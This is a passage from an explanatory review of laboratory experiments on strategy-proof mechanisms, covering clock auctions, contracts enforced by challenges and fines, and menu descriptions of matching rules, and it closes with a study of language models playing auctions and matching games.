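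Brown and colleagues tested four ways of carrying out the rule with 160 students in Texas. Each student earned 20 points minus the distance between her ideal and what she received, and could see her partner's ideal as well as her own. In the obviously strategy-proof version, both started at 10 and chose to move up by one, move down by one or stay. If they chose opposite directions, their amounts kept moving one unit at a time until someone stopped. In another version, both reported at the same time, and each saw the other's current report and the resulting division on the screen. They could change their reports until time ran out, and only the final ones counted.

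| Procedure | Pairs reaching the intended division |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous reports | 49% |
| One person reports after seeing the other's report | 54% |
| Obviously strategy-proof steps | 44% |
| Simultaneous reports with live feedback | 74% |

At individual steps, students in the step-by-step procedure made the dominant choice 68 percent of the time, while only 35 percent of simultaneous reports were truthful. But the harder problems required up to seven correct moves in a row, and only 46 percent of students were right at every step that the experimenters could observe. Students had the most trouble with the first move, which 57 percent got right. Once they were moving towards their ideal, they continued 95 percent of the time, but only 61 percent stopped when they reached it. Those who had started in the wrong direction stopped at only 28 percent of the chances they had.

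Misreports were also less likely to change the result when people reported simultaneously. Suppose the ideals are 13 and 3, so the intended division is 13 and 7. If the first person is truthful, the second can report any number from 0 to 7 without changing the result. Both people were truthful in only 14 percent of pairs, yet about half the pairs reached the intended division. Brown and colleagues note that the step-by-step procedure often rules out such lucky combinations of reports.

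Live feedback helped students by showing them what each report would earn against their partner's current choice. With feedback, 88 percent ended with a best reply to the partner's final report and 50 percent reported truthfully, compared with 71 percent and 35 percent of students who reported without it.

Seeing the partner's report did not by itself make people truthful. Students who moved second saw a fixed report, and 86 percent chose a best reply, but only 37 percent truthfully reported their ideal. Several numbers are often equally good replies to one fixed report. With live feedback, the partner's report kept changing, and in 73 percent of cases the truthful report was the only one that would have been best against everything the student saw, compared with 13 percent for students who moved second. Live feedback showed students many of the cases they would otherwise have had to imagine,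 and a truthful report was a best reply in all of them.

The live version had only 24 participants in two sessions, so its exact success rate is uncertain. The students may also have used their tentative reports to coordinate, which is easier for two people than for the thousands in a national match. Some school systems, including those in Inner Mongolia and in Wake County, North Carolina, nevertheless show applicants similar information while they are still choosing.

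## Games that require players to look ahead

Choosing step by step spares people from imagining some cases, but it can require them to plan. To tell which move is best now, a player may have to foresee her own later moves or those of other people. Obvious dominance assumes that she can easily foresee her own moves, which is unrealistic in games such as chess.

When White can force a win in chess, the worst possible result of following the winning strategy is a win, and no departure from it can do better. The winning strategy is therefore obviously dominant, as Pycia and Troyan point out, but White may have to plan many moves ahead to find it. Li notes that players often miss the winning strategy even in positions that computers have solved.

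### Planning none, one or all of one's later moves

In the 2023 version of their paper, Pycia and Troyan classify games by how far ahead a player has to plan. Each time she moves, she plans for that move and the next *k* times she might have to move. Her plan passes their test if the worst outcome that can follow it is at least as good as the best outcome that can follow any other current move. The worst and best cases allow for anything other people might do and anything she might do at moves she has not planned. She can make a new plan at her next move.

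If *k* is infinite, she can plan all her later moves, and the test is the same as obvious dominance. If *k* is 1, Pycia and Troyan call the test one-step dominance. If *k* is 0, she plans only her current move, and they call it strong obvious dominance. A plan that passes the test for one value of *k* also passes for any larger *k*.

Suppose a player can take a sum of money or pass. If she passes twice, she chooses between two final sums:

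| Game | First offer | Second offer | Final choice | Later moves she must plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3 | $1 | $5 or nothing | two |
| B | $3 | $3 | $5 or nothing | one |
| C | $3 | $3 | $5 or $3 | none |

In all three games, passing twice and then choosing $5 is obviously dominant. In game C, the player can see without planning that passing is safe, because no later choice could leave her with less than $3. In game B, a bad final choice could leave her with nothing, but she can plan to take the second offer, which guarantees the $3 she could have now. In game A, that plan would leave her with $1, so she has to plan as far as the final $5 to see that she should pass. Brown and colleagues explain the criteria with a similar game.

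When the player in game B reaches the second offer, she drops her plan to take it and passes again, because she can now plan her final choice. A bidder in a clock auction can reason the same way. In an example from Li, a bidder values the object at $40, and the price is $2 and rises in $1 steps. If she leaves now, she gets nothing. If she stays and plans to leave at $3, she may win at $2 and gain $38, and at worst she still gets nothing. At $3 she can make the same argument about leaving at $4. By always planning to leave at the next price, she stays in until the price reaches her value, as she should.

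She does need to plan that one step. If she could not predict her own later moves, she would have to allow for staying in past $40 and losing money, so staying is not strongly obviously dominant. Leaving is not strongly obviously dominant either, because it gives up a possible bargain. A shop's fixed price and taking turns to choose from what is left both meet this strictest standard, because each person decides once and cannot spoil the result later. Pycia and Troyan prove that a designer can replace any mechanism that meets the standard with one in which each participant moves at most once, usually to choose from a menu. They suggest that this helps explain why fixed prices are so common.

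A designer who limits how much planning a game requires has fewer options. At a fixed price of $15, the first customer may buy an object she values at $18 even though someone else values it at $30. A clock auction would sell it to the person who values it at $30. Pycia and Troyan prove that for any two values of *k*, some outcomes can be achieved in some settings with the larger value but not the smaller. In single-object auctions, though, the designer loses nothing by requiring one-step dominance instead of obvious dominance, because the personal-clock auctions described earlier require only one step of planning. In problems without money, the one-step test rules out the millipede games that require long plans.

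Planning ahead and contingent reasoning are separate difficulties for players. Under Zhang's condition of action-proofness, a player can ignore what she will do later but must still compare her current options case by case. With obvious dominance, she doesn't need to make that comparison but may need a long plan. Neither condition implies the other. The amount of planning that is too much also depends on the player. *An Algorithmic Theory of Simplicity in Mechanism Design* (2024) suggests that obvious strategy-proofness is simple enough for software agents that have all their data from the start and never need retraining, because they can plan without limit.

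Some results from the matching experiments fit this ranking. Students in Berlin had more trouble when they had to turn down an object they owned and wait than when they could take their favourite and leave. Waiting is safe only for someone who can count on making a sensible choice later. The rationing experiment also showed that longer sequences give people more chances to make a mistake.

### Relying on other people's choices

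In these tests, a player doesn't have to predict what other people will do, because the worst and best cases allow for everything they might do. In many other mechanisms, her best choice depends on what she expects of them. Li gives the example of a seller and a buyer who name prices at the same time and trade if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. If they trade at the price halfway between the two, the seller's best choice depends on what the buyer will name, which depends on what the buyer expects the seller to name, and so on.

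If the buyer and seller instead trade at the seller's price, the buyer should name what the good is worth to her, since she cannot affect the price. The seller then needs only to estimate her value and trust that she will not turn down a good deal. Börgers and Li (2019, a different Li) call such mechanisms strategically simple. Contracts that depend on threats usually require more trust, because each side must rely on the other to respond sensibly to events that should never happen.

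### A contract backed by a threat

Suppose a buyer and a seller want the price of a good to depend on its quality. Both will know the quality when they trade, but no court can verify it, so their contract cannot tie the price directly to quality. Moore and Repullo (1988) showed that the parties can often solve this problem with reports, challenges and fines.

In a simple version, the good is worth 20 or 10 to the buyer. She reports one of these values, and the price is half of what she reports. The seller can accept her report or challenge it. If he challenges, she immediately pays a fine of 10 and receives a new offer. The new price is 15 if she reported 10, and 25 if she reported 20. If she accepts, the seller receives the new price and her fine. If she refuses, there is no sale and the seller also pays a fine of 10. Leaving aside the seller's costs, the results are:

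| True value | Report | Seller challenges | Buyer's best reply | Buyer earns | Seller earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | no | | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | yes | refuses | −10 | −10 |
| 20 | 10 | no | | 15 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | yes | accepts | −5 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | no | | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | yes | refuses | −10 | −10 |
| 10 | 20 | no | | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | yes | refuses | −10 | −10 |

Game theorists solve such games by backward induction, starting with the last move. After a report of 10, a buyer who values the good at 20 accepts the offer of 15, because she loses 5 instead of 10. A buyer who values it at 10 refuses, because buying would cost her another 5, and neither buyer accepts an offer of 25.

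The seller can therefore earn 25 instead of 5 by challenging a buyer who reports 10 for a good worth 20. If he challenges any other report, the buyer will refuse the new offer and he will lose 10, so he challenges only the false report of 10. If the good is worth 20, the buyer expects to earn 10 by telling the truth and to lose 5 by lying. If it is worth 10, she expects to earn 5 by telling the truth and nothing by reporting 20. She therefore tells the truth, the seller doesn't challenge her, and nobody pays a fine.

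But telling the truth is not a dominant strategy. Suppose a buyer who values the good at 20 expects the seller to challenge a truthful report with probability *q* and a lie with probability *r*. She expects to earn 10 − 20*q* from telling the truth and 15 − 20*r* from lying, so the truth is better only if *r* is more than 25 percentage points higher than *q*. She has to trust the seller to understand his own interests, and he has to trust her to understand hers if he challenges her.

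### Buyers who feared an unjustified challenge

*The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2018) tested a contract of this kind with 348 students in Melbourne. The good was worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, the price was again half the reported value, and both fines were 25. After a challenge, the buyer could buy at 25 if she had reported 20, or at 75 if she had reported 70. Students kept their roles and changed partners every round. In 10 of their 20 rounds, both traders knew the value exactly.

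In those rounds, buyers reported 20 for a good worth 70 in 30.8 percent of cases. The rest of the mechanism worked almost as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged 93.4 percent of these lies but fewer than 5 percent of truthful reports. Buyers accepted over 90 percent of the offers that followed a lie and refused those that followed a truthful report of 70. Lying became somewhat less common with practice but levelled off at about a quarter of cases.

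In a second experiment, with 90 new participants, the researchers asked the buyers to estimate how likely sellers were to challenge them, and paid them for accurate answers:

| Report for a good worth 70 | Buyers' average estimate | Actual rate of challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 30.4% | 9.1% |
| False | 58.7% | 85.0% |

A truthful buyer earned 35 if the seller accepted her report and lost 25 if he challenged it. A buyer who lied earned 60 if he accepted her report and 20 if he challenged it. Based on buyers' average estimates of how often sellers would challenge, telling the truth would earn about 17 on average and lying about 37. At the actual challenge rates, telling the truth earned about 30 and lying 26. Many buyers therefore lied because they overestimated how often sellers would challenge truthful reports and underestimated how often they would challenge lies.

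By their own estimates, buyers would have earned more by lying in 73 percent of the cases where they told the truth. Many of them were apparently honest because they preferred to be, not because of the fines. Someone who tested the mechanism only by counting truthful reports would overestimate how well the threat of fines worked.

Buyers who lied in every round never saw how a seller would respond to the truth, so their mistaken beliefs could persist through 30 or 40 rounds. About 27 percent of buyers in this second experiment lied in each of the last ten rounds, and these buyers told two-thirds of the lies in those rounds.

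To test whether fear of unjustified challenges caused the lies, Aghion and colleagues stopped sellers from challenging a report of 70. With 82 new participants, lying fell by about 16 percentage points when both traders knew the value. Among participants who had already played ten rounds with less certain information, only 7.1 percent of reports for a good worth 70 were lies.

Aghion and colleagues attribute the buyers' fear to doubts about the sellers' rationality. But a buyer might also expect an unjustified challenge because she has not worked out how much it would cost the seller. Removing these challenges reduces lying in either case, so the experiment does not show how many lies came from each cause. An experimenter could separate the two causes by replacing the seller with a computer and telling buyers only that it challenges when a challenge earns it more. Buyers who only doubted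 other people's rationality should then tell the truth, while those who could not work out what the computer would gain might still lie.

### A small doubt about the value

In the other ten rounds, each trader saw a ball whose colour indicated the value correctly 95 or 90 percent of the time. This small doubt undermines the backward-induction argument. Suppose everyone reports honestly and challenges only lies. If a buyer sees a low signal, truthfully reports 20 and is challenged, she infers that the seller saw a high signal. The two signals are equally reliable, so the good is equally likely to be worth 70 or 20, or 45 on average, and she should accept the offer of 25. But if the seller expects her to accept, he can profit by challenging her even when he too saw a low signal, so honest reports and justified challenges can no longer form an equilibrium.

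Buyers' rate of lying after a high signal rose from 30.8 percent to 45.9 percent when signals were 95 percent reliable, and to 52.2 percent when they were 90 percent reliable. In further sessions, lying was about as common with 99 percent reliability as with 95 percent. Buyers became more optimistic about getting away with a lie and more afraid that sellers would challenge the truth. These changes in belief were probably the main reason lying increased, rather than buyers working out the new equilibrium. But sellers who had seen a high signal still challenged more than 85 percent of low reports.

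### Buyers who punished a justified challenge

A threat can also fail when players predict one another well. In Fehr, Powell and Wilkening's *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (2014), the seller first chose how much effort to put into a good, and more effort raised its value to the buyer. The buyer then reported that value under a mechanism like Moore and Repullo's. Buyers typically understated the value slightly, and sellers seldom challenged them. When sellers did challenge, buyers refused 80 percent of the new offers, so both sides paid fines and lost the sale.

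These buyers would have earned more by accepting. Fehr and colleagues argue that random mistakes cannot explain so many refusals, because buyers making random mistakes would also have accepted more of the offers they should have refused. They attribute the refusals to retaliation. Buyers who had scored high two weeks earlier on a questionnaire about returning unkind acts were more likely to tell small lies. Sellers correctly expected buyers to refuse, and buyers correctly expected sellers not to challenge their small lies.

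Refusing the new offer in retaliation costs the buyer less when her lie is smaller. Suppose the good is worth 200 to her and the new offer is always 5 more than she reported. Refusing costs her 95 if she reported 100, but only 5 if she reported 190. She has already paid the fine in both cases, so it doesn't add to the cost of refusing.

The *Online Appendix* to Fehr, Powell and Wilkening's 2021 article gives a general formula. If the good is worth *v* to the buyer, the new price is *c*, and the two fines are *F*<sub>B</sub> and *F*<sub>S</sub>, the buyer gives up

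(*v* − *c*) / (*c* + *F*<sub>B</sub> + *F*<sub>S</sub>)

for every unit of money she takes from the seller by refusing. In the example with values of 20 and 10, she gives up 5 to cost him 35, or about 14 cents per dollar. In the Melbourne experiment with values of 70 and 20, retaliation cost 60 cents per dollar when both traders knew the value. Aghion and colleagues made it expensive on purpose. They cite estimates from Fehr's data that people will pay between 17 and 46 cents to take a dollar from a seller who has rightly challenged them. Retaliation is therefore an unlikely explanation for the lies in Melbourne, but it could easily undermine the contract in the numerical example.

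Fehr and colleagues tried two fixes that kept the theoretical incentives intact. Giving buyers a larger gain from telling the truth reduced small lies, but buyers still refused many of the offers that followed a challenge. Reducing the fine led some buyers to report the lowest possible value and accept the fine, and only 34.5 percent of reports were truthful. When traders could opt out, only 35 percent of pairs kept the version with the larger gain, and 36 percent kept the version with the smaller fine.

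### Redesigned contracts

The published article, *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021), takes retaliation into account in the design of the contract. Its new mechanism is meant to make sellers feel wronged exactly when they should challenge, so that their wish to retaliate makes them more willing to challenge. Fehr and colleagues report that this mechanism achieved high rates of truth-telling and high efficiency.

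In *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023) developed a two-stage mechanism based on simultaneous reports. In theory, it works if players are rational and initially expect the others to be rational, whatever they conclude after a surprising move. It also works despite the small doubts about the facts that caused the earlier contract to fail.

In the experiments, the new mechanism performed well both when traders knew all the facts and when they did not. It also encouraged efficient investment when both sides had to invest before trading. It produced more truth-telling and better outcomes than several other mechanisms from the literature, and people were willing to use it when given the choice. The failures of the earlier contracts therefore do not show that people cannot use multi-stage mechanisms. A designer has to consider what players may believe and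 feel after an unexpected move, as well as which actions would earn them the most.

### One game, played at once or in turn

Some multi-stage games are easier than the same games played in a single step. In *An extensive game as a guide for solving a normal game*, Glazer and Rubinstein (1996) argued that moving in sequence can help players see how to solve a game that they would find harder if they all chose complete plans at once.

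If the buyer who values the good at 20 and the seller must each submit a complete plan, they could solve the game by repeatedly discarding bad plans. First, the buyer discards "report 10 and refuse the new offer", because once she is challenged, she loses less by accepting the offer. The seller can then discard any plan that leaves a report of 10 unchallenged. Finally, the buyer can discard any plan to lie by reporting 10. These are the steps of backward induction, but a list of complete plans does not show the players where to begin. When they move in turn, they can see that they should start with the last move.

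Schotter, Weigelt and Wilson (1994) found that laboratory players behaved more as the theory predicts when they saw a game as a sequence of moves than when they saw it as a table of simultaneous choices.

Benndorf, Kübler and Normann studied a disclosure game in which people can pay to reveal private information. Suppose four job applicants are worth 100, 80, 60 and 40 to an employer, and each can reveal her worth at a cost of 5. The employer pays each applicant who doesn't reveal her worth the average for that group. The best applicant reveals her worth, because 95 is more than the overall average of 70. The average of the other three is then 60, so the second applicant also does better by revealing. The last two applicants then average 50, so the third reveals too.

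If everyone decides at once, the third applicant has to predict the first two decisions. If she thinks that everyone else will stay silent, she will expect to earn 70 by doing the same. But if she decides after the better applicants and can see that they have revealed their worth, she only has to compare 55 with 50. In the experiment, sequential decisions and a lower cost of disclosure each led more people to reveal their information, and almost everyone did so when the two were combined.

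When players move in turn, those who move later can see what they would otherwise have to predict, but the first player still has to look ahead. In Melbourne, sellers who faced a lie almost always challenged it, and buyers who faced a new offer usually made the right choice. The mistakes came mainly in the opening report, when a buyer had to imagine both situations. Moving early is easier in a clock auction, because a bidder can always avoid a loss by planning to leave at the next price. An honest buyer in Melbourne had no such protection, since an unjustified challenge would cost her at least 25.

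Adding stages can also make the reasoning longer. Abreu and Matsushima proposed a mechanism that divides a decision into many small parts and fines whoever is first to lie about one of them. Suppose a player could gain $12 in total by lying, and the fine is $2. With four parts, each lie could gain her $3, which is more than the fine. With 12 parts, each lie could gain her only $1, so she would rather tell the truth about the first part than be the first to lie. Once everyone understands this, the same argument applies to the second part, and then to the third. In theory nobody lies, but the players may need 12 rounds of reasoning to conclude this.

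Sefton and Yavaş (1996) tested such mechanisms with four, eight and 12 stages. Aghion and colleagues report that the four-stage mechanism worked better than the two longer ones, even though only the longer ones gave players the right incentives. Katok, Sefton and Yavaş (2002) compared simultaneous and sequential versions and concluded that people carry out only a few steps of reasoning in either. Because of these findings, Aghion and colleagues chose a contract that requires only two steps of backward induction, but many of their buyers still did not trust the sellers enough to tell the truth.

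## Explaining the rules without changing the game

Designers often cannot change the sequence of moves. Deferred acceptance with general priorities has no obviously strategy-proof version, and a step-by-step procedure is impractical if thousands of families must each respond several times while everyone else waits. Designers can still change how they explain the rules. The passive clock, which resolved a sealed bid on the screen, improved bids without changing the rules. Zhang calls such a presentation a cheap hint because it leaves the incentives unchanged. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Mechanism Descriptions*, look for wordings that make it easier to see why telling the truth is best.

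### Describing what a player can get

Their method, a menu description, addresses one participant at a time and has two steps. The first uses the other participants' reports to work out her menu, the set of outcomes she can still get. The second uses her own report to give her the outcome she likes best on that menu.

Let *f*(*r*, *s*) be what she receives if she reports *r* and the others report *s*. Her menu is

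*M*(*s*) = {*f*(*r*, *s*) : *r* is any report she could make}.

The menu *M*(*s*) depends only on *s*, so the participant cannot change it. Telling the truth is a dominant strategy exactly when, for every *s*, her truthful report gives her the best outcome in *M*(*s*). Every strategy-proof mechanism therefore has a menu description. A designer could always produce one by running the rules once for each report the participant might make, but participants would probably find that explanation confusing, so the difficulty is finding a simple one.

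For the second-price auction, the two descriptions amount to this:

| Traditional description | Menu description |
|---|---|
| The highest bidder wins the item and pays the second-highest bid. | Your "price to win" is the highest bid that anyone else makes. If you bid more than this, you win the item and pay that price. |

A bidder's menu has two options: buying the object at the highest rival bid, or getting nothing and paying nothing. If the object is worth $10 to her, bidding $10 gets her the better option whatever the highest rival bid is.

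The second example is median voting, in which three people each vote for a number from 1 to 5. Each voter has a favourite number and likes the others less the further they are from it. In the traditional description, the computer sorts the three votes and the middle one wins. In the menu description, the "obtainable numbers" are the other two votes and every number between them, and the obtainable number closest to the voter's own vote wins. For example, if the others vote 2 and 4, a voter whose favourite is 5 can get 2, 3 or 4, and voting 5 gets her 4, the best of the three. Median voting has no obviously strategy-proof version either.

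### Better votes but no better bids

Gonczarowski and colleagues tested both pairs of descriptions on 200 Americans recruited online. Participants voted in ten elections and then bid in ten second-price auctions with five bidders, while the computer chose the other votes and bids at random. For each game, half the participants read the traditional description and half the menu description. All participants had a practice round, examples and comprehension questions, but no strategic advice.

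| | Traditional | Menu |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for one's favourite number | 70% | 80% |
| People who voted for it in all ten rounds | 26% | 52% |
| Bids within 10 cents of one's value | 37% | 34% |

The improvement in voting is statistically significant, while the small difference in bidding could be due to chance.

The menu description of the vote was harder to follow. Only 68 of its 100 readers answered every comprehension question correctly at the first attempt, compared with 88 readers of the traditional one. But those 68 people voted for their favourite 87 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the other menu readers. Among readers of the traditional description, people who made no mistakes voted for their favourite hardly more often than the rest (70 and 67 percent). Understanding how the winner emerges seems to help people see why a truthful vote is best, but only if they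 have read the menu version. The 87 percent may partly reflect ability, because fewer people passed the harder test. The overall gain of 10 percentage points does not have this problem, because the experimenters assigned the descriptions at random.

The two auction descriptions may have been too similar to produce a difference, since the menu version does little more than switch the order of two sentences. The menu version may even have confused people. In the comprehension questions, 18 people who read it wrote that a winner would pay her own bid, compared with eight who read the traditional description. Gonczarowski and colleagues had hoped the menu would prevent this mistake.

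Esponda and Vespa reduced overbidding by more than half when they reworded an auction so that people bid only for the case where the rival made the one bid that mattered. A bidder who reads a menu description learns that her bid does not set the price, but she still has to notice which rival bids make her choice matter. The auctions were too different for a direct comparison, but directing a bidder to the relevant case may help more than explaining how the price is set.

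### A menu of schools

Describing what an applicant can get is much harder in deferred acceptance. Gonczarowski and colleagues found a way that needs only one run of the procedure. The computer leaves the applicant out and lets the schools make offers to everyone else, in order of priority, until no school has anyone left to ask. The applicant can then get into any school that ranks her above the person it ended up with, or that still has an empty place. She attends whichever of these is highest on her list.

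In the earlier example, Dan, Eva and Finn competed for one place each at Hill, Lake and Park. If the computer leaves Finn out, Hill makes an offer to Dan and Lake makes one to Eva. Park tries Eva and then Dan, but both prefer the offers they have. Hill ranks Dan above Finn, and Lake ranks Eva above Finn, so Finn can get only Park. The same calculation for each applicant gives:

| Applicant left out | Who the schools end up with | Schools on the applicant's menu | Result |
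|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | Hill: Finn, Lake: Eva, Park: nobody | Hill, Park | Hill |
| Eva | Hill: Finn, Lake: Dan, Park: nobody | Lake, Park | Lake |
| Finn | Hill: Dan, Lake: Eva, Park: nobody | Park | Park |

These are the same places that deferred acceptance assigned earlier. If Dan had preferred Park to Hill, Finn's menu would have included Hill as well. Finn does not have to trace a chain of rejections to see this, because the computer works out the menu before it uses his list.

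The disadvantage is that applicants cannot easily see that everyone will get a different place. In the calculations for Dan and Eva, Finn holds a place at Hill, though he goes to Park. The usual description shows clearly that no two people get the same place, but not that honest lists are best. Gonczarowski and colleagues prove that a small change to it would not show both. Working out everyone's place while reading applicants' lists from the top, and determining one applicant's menu along the way, requires keeping track of almost everything on every list. The usual description requires keeping track of only one provisional assignment at a time.

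The usual description of top trading cycles needs only a small change to become a menu description. The computer first makes all the trades it can among the other applicants, and the person reading the description can then have any place that is left. The usual description of serial dictatorship is already a menu description, since the places left when her turn comes are her menu. Yet a third of the lists in Li's one-round experiment with serial dictatorship were wrong. A menu description can shorten the argument for honesty, but it doesn't ensure that people notice the argument.

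### Understanding the procedure and understanding the incentive

In *Strategy-Proofness Made Simpler* (2025), Katuščák and Kittsteiner tested a similar description of top trading cycles. They emphasized that an applicant gets the position she ranked highest among those available to her, and that only other people's lists determine which positions are available. The computer finds those positions by, in effect, running the procedure for every list she might submit. Participants also read a short summary. More of them reported truthfully than with the usual description, and the increase was larger among people who were better with numbers. As with the vote, the new explanation helped most where people could follow it, so it might widen the gap between applicants who find such rules easy and those who do not.

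In a later experiment on deferred acceptance, Gonczarowski, Heffetz, Thomas and Guy Ishai (2024) tested separately whether people could work out the procedure's results and whether they understood that a truthful list is best. Many participants learned to calculate the results from either full description, though the menu version was harder. But participants who could calculate the results did not necessarily understand the incentive to be truthful, and understanding of that incentive was similar with both descriptions.

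A much shorter text worked better. Participants read that other people's lists determine which places they can get, and that they will receive whichever of those places they ranked highest. The text left out how the computer works out those places. Its readers understood the incentive far better than people who had no information, and better than people who read an explanation based on the textbook definition of strategy-proofness.

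The effects on the lists people submitted were small on average. But participants whose understanding of the incentive was above a certain level ranked truthfully at very high rates. These people may also have been more careful or more able than the rest, so the experiment does not show that the same understanding would make everyone truthful.

### Following advice and seeing why it is right

Applicants who read the short text have to take a fact about the procedure on trust. Advice goes further by telling them what to do. Masuda and co-authors (2022) tested advice with 252 students in Osaka, who bid in groups of three for two identical units. Some groups used Vickrey's auction, in which bidding one's values is a dominant strategy. Others used an auction in which winners pay their own bids, so bidding one's values never earns a profit.

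After a quiz on the rules, some groups in each auction read that they would earn the most by bidding their values, whatever the others bid. The text also asked them to consider whether this was true and left them free to ignore it. The share of bids exactly equal to the bidder's values was:

| | No advice | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey auction | 20.6% | 46.9% |
| Winners pay their own bids | 5.8% | 8.3% |

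The advice was false in the second auction, so the researchers use its effect there, 2.5 percentage points, to measure mere obedience. Subtracting this from the 26.3-point increase in the Vickrey auction leaves about 24 points. Obedience may account for more of the increase than this estimate suggests. Students can easily see that they earn nothing by paying their full value, so those who follow any advice that isn't plainly bad would reject it in the second auction but accept it in the Vickrey auction.

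Students also showed signs of understanding. The advice had more effect on those with perfect quiz scores, who were better able to check it against the rules. But even with the advice, more than half of the bids in the Vickrey auction differed from the bidder's values. Advice also helped in Ausubel's clock auction, where bidding one's values is not dominant.

Serizawa, Shimada and Tse (2024), in *Toward an Understanding of Insincere Bidding in a Vickrey Auction Experiment*, tried to teach students why bidding their values was best without telling them to do it. All 184 students took a first quiz on the rules of the same two-unit auction. Half then took a second quiz on six possible pairs of bids for a bidder with given values. One pair matched the values, and the questions let students discover that it was the best choice. The other half only practised calculating payoffs. Both groups earned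 money for correct answers and heard the answers explained.

Students who took the quiz with hints bid their values more often, especially those who scored higher on it. The hints helped both against other students and against robots whose bids came from a known random distribution. Some bids against robots still differed from students' values, so spite and doubts about other people can explain only part of the errors. The quiz is better evidence of understanding than the response to advice, but its paid questions and explained answers made it more like a lesson than a new description of the rules.

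A more detailed explanation does not always make people report more truthfully. In *The effectiveness of top-down advice in strategy-proof mechanisms* (2018), Guillen and Hakimov used top trading cycles to assign essay topics to first-year economics students. Telling students that truthful reports were best increased truthfulness, while a detailed explanation of the procedure reduced it.

People can submit a truthful list without understanding the incentive to do so. In *Strategy-proofness in experimental matching markets*, Guillen and Veszteg (2025) created versions of top trading cycles and deferred acceptance in which the dominant strategy is to submit one's true ranking in reverse order. Only 13 to 29 percent of choices in these versions were compatible with rational play. The researchers conclude that about half of the truthful lists in the ordinary versions came from people who reported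 their true order without thinking strategically. Advice to be truthful may work partly because it recommends what many people would do by default.

People who rely on advice to be truthful cannot tell good advice from bad, though why they are truthful may not matter to a designer who cares only about the outcome. Li describes how Google appealed to Nobel Prize-winning economics to promote an advertising auction that it wrongly believed to be strategy-proof. The American residency match also mentioned a Nobel Prize when it introduced a video advising applicants to rank jobs truthfully, and that advice was sound. Someone who knew only about the prizes could not have told which claim was true.

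### Pricing a card worth two dollars

Some people choose badly because they misunderstand the rules. Evidence comes from the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, which economists use to measure how much an object is worth to someone. The owner names the lowest price she would accept, and the experimenter draws a price at random. If the random price is at least as high as hers, she sells at the random price. Otherwise she keeps the object.

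Suppose the object is a card that she can exchange for $2, and the random price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $6. She should ask for $2. Asking for $3 changes the result only when the random price is between $2 and $3, and she then keeps a $2 card she could have sold for more. The argument is the same as for bidding one's value in a second-price auction, except that she has no rivals to misjudge or try to beat.

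Cason and Plott (2014) gave people a card of known value and found that most of them named the wrong price. Only about one in six asked for roughly what the card was worth. Cason and Plott concluded that many had misread the game, believing that a seller receives the price she names. Under those rules, someone who asks for *a* dollars sells with probability (6 − *a*)/6 and otherwise keeps the $2 card, so she earns on average

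[*a*(6 − *a*) + 2*a*] / 6,

which is highest at *a* = 4. Asking for $4 is therefore a sensible answer to the wrong question. Under the actual rules it costs her about 33 cents on average, because the random price falls between $2 and $4 a third of the time and she then loses $1 on average. An economist who did not know what the card was worth might conclude that she valued it at $4. Cason and Plott warn that such mistakes can look like unusual preferences.

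People can name the wrong price because they misread the rules, or because they know the rules but overlook the relevant prices. Those who misread the rules need a clearer statement of them, while those who overlook prices need help working through the cases. Martin and Muñoz-Rodriguez studied the procedure with an aid to contingent reasoning, and attribute part of the mispricing to the mental effort of working through the cases.

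Misunderstanding the rules explains only some of the errors in auctions. Participants in Gonczarowski and colleagues' experiment had to enter the correct answers to comprehension questions before they could bid, yet little more than a third of their bids were close to their values. Most of the students in Masuda's experiment understood the auction rules thoroughly before they began, but without advice only a fifth of bids in the Vickrey auction matched the bidder's value.

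### The same aids for language models

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, gave similar aids to four language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. They chose models that could follow the tasks but still made errors, because more capable models were already close to truthful play. In second-price auctions with values from $0 to $49, the four models bid $2.67 below their values on average, whereas people usually bid too much. An ascending clock reduced the shortfall to about $0.50. Under sealed bids, a text laying out the payoffs from winning and losing reduced the average error size from $3.20 to $1.29, though the text also stated that a bid does not set the price. In deferred acceptance, a similar text reduced the share of school pairs ranked in the wrong order from 4.2 to 1.7 percent. The menu description of the auction had no detectable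 effect, as with people. Prompts to plan the rounds of the matching procedure, or to consider what opponents would do or believe, made play worse overall.

The models wrote a short plan before each bid. Under sealed bids, the most common plan was to bid just below the value to keep a profit, which would make sense if winners paid their own bids. Laying out the payoffs improved the bids, though the evidence for this is weaker once Zhu and colleagues account for having tested twenty prompts. It did not make the models state the payment rule correctly more often. A prompt to consider the worst case changed the plans without improving the bids. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, found that language models ranked their options truthfully in deferred acceptance much more often than people had in comparable experiments.
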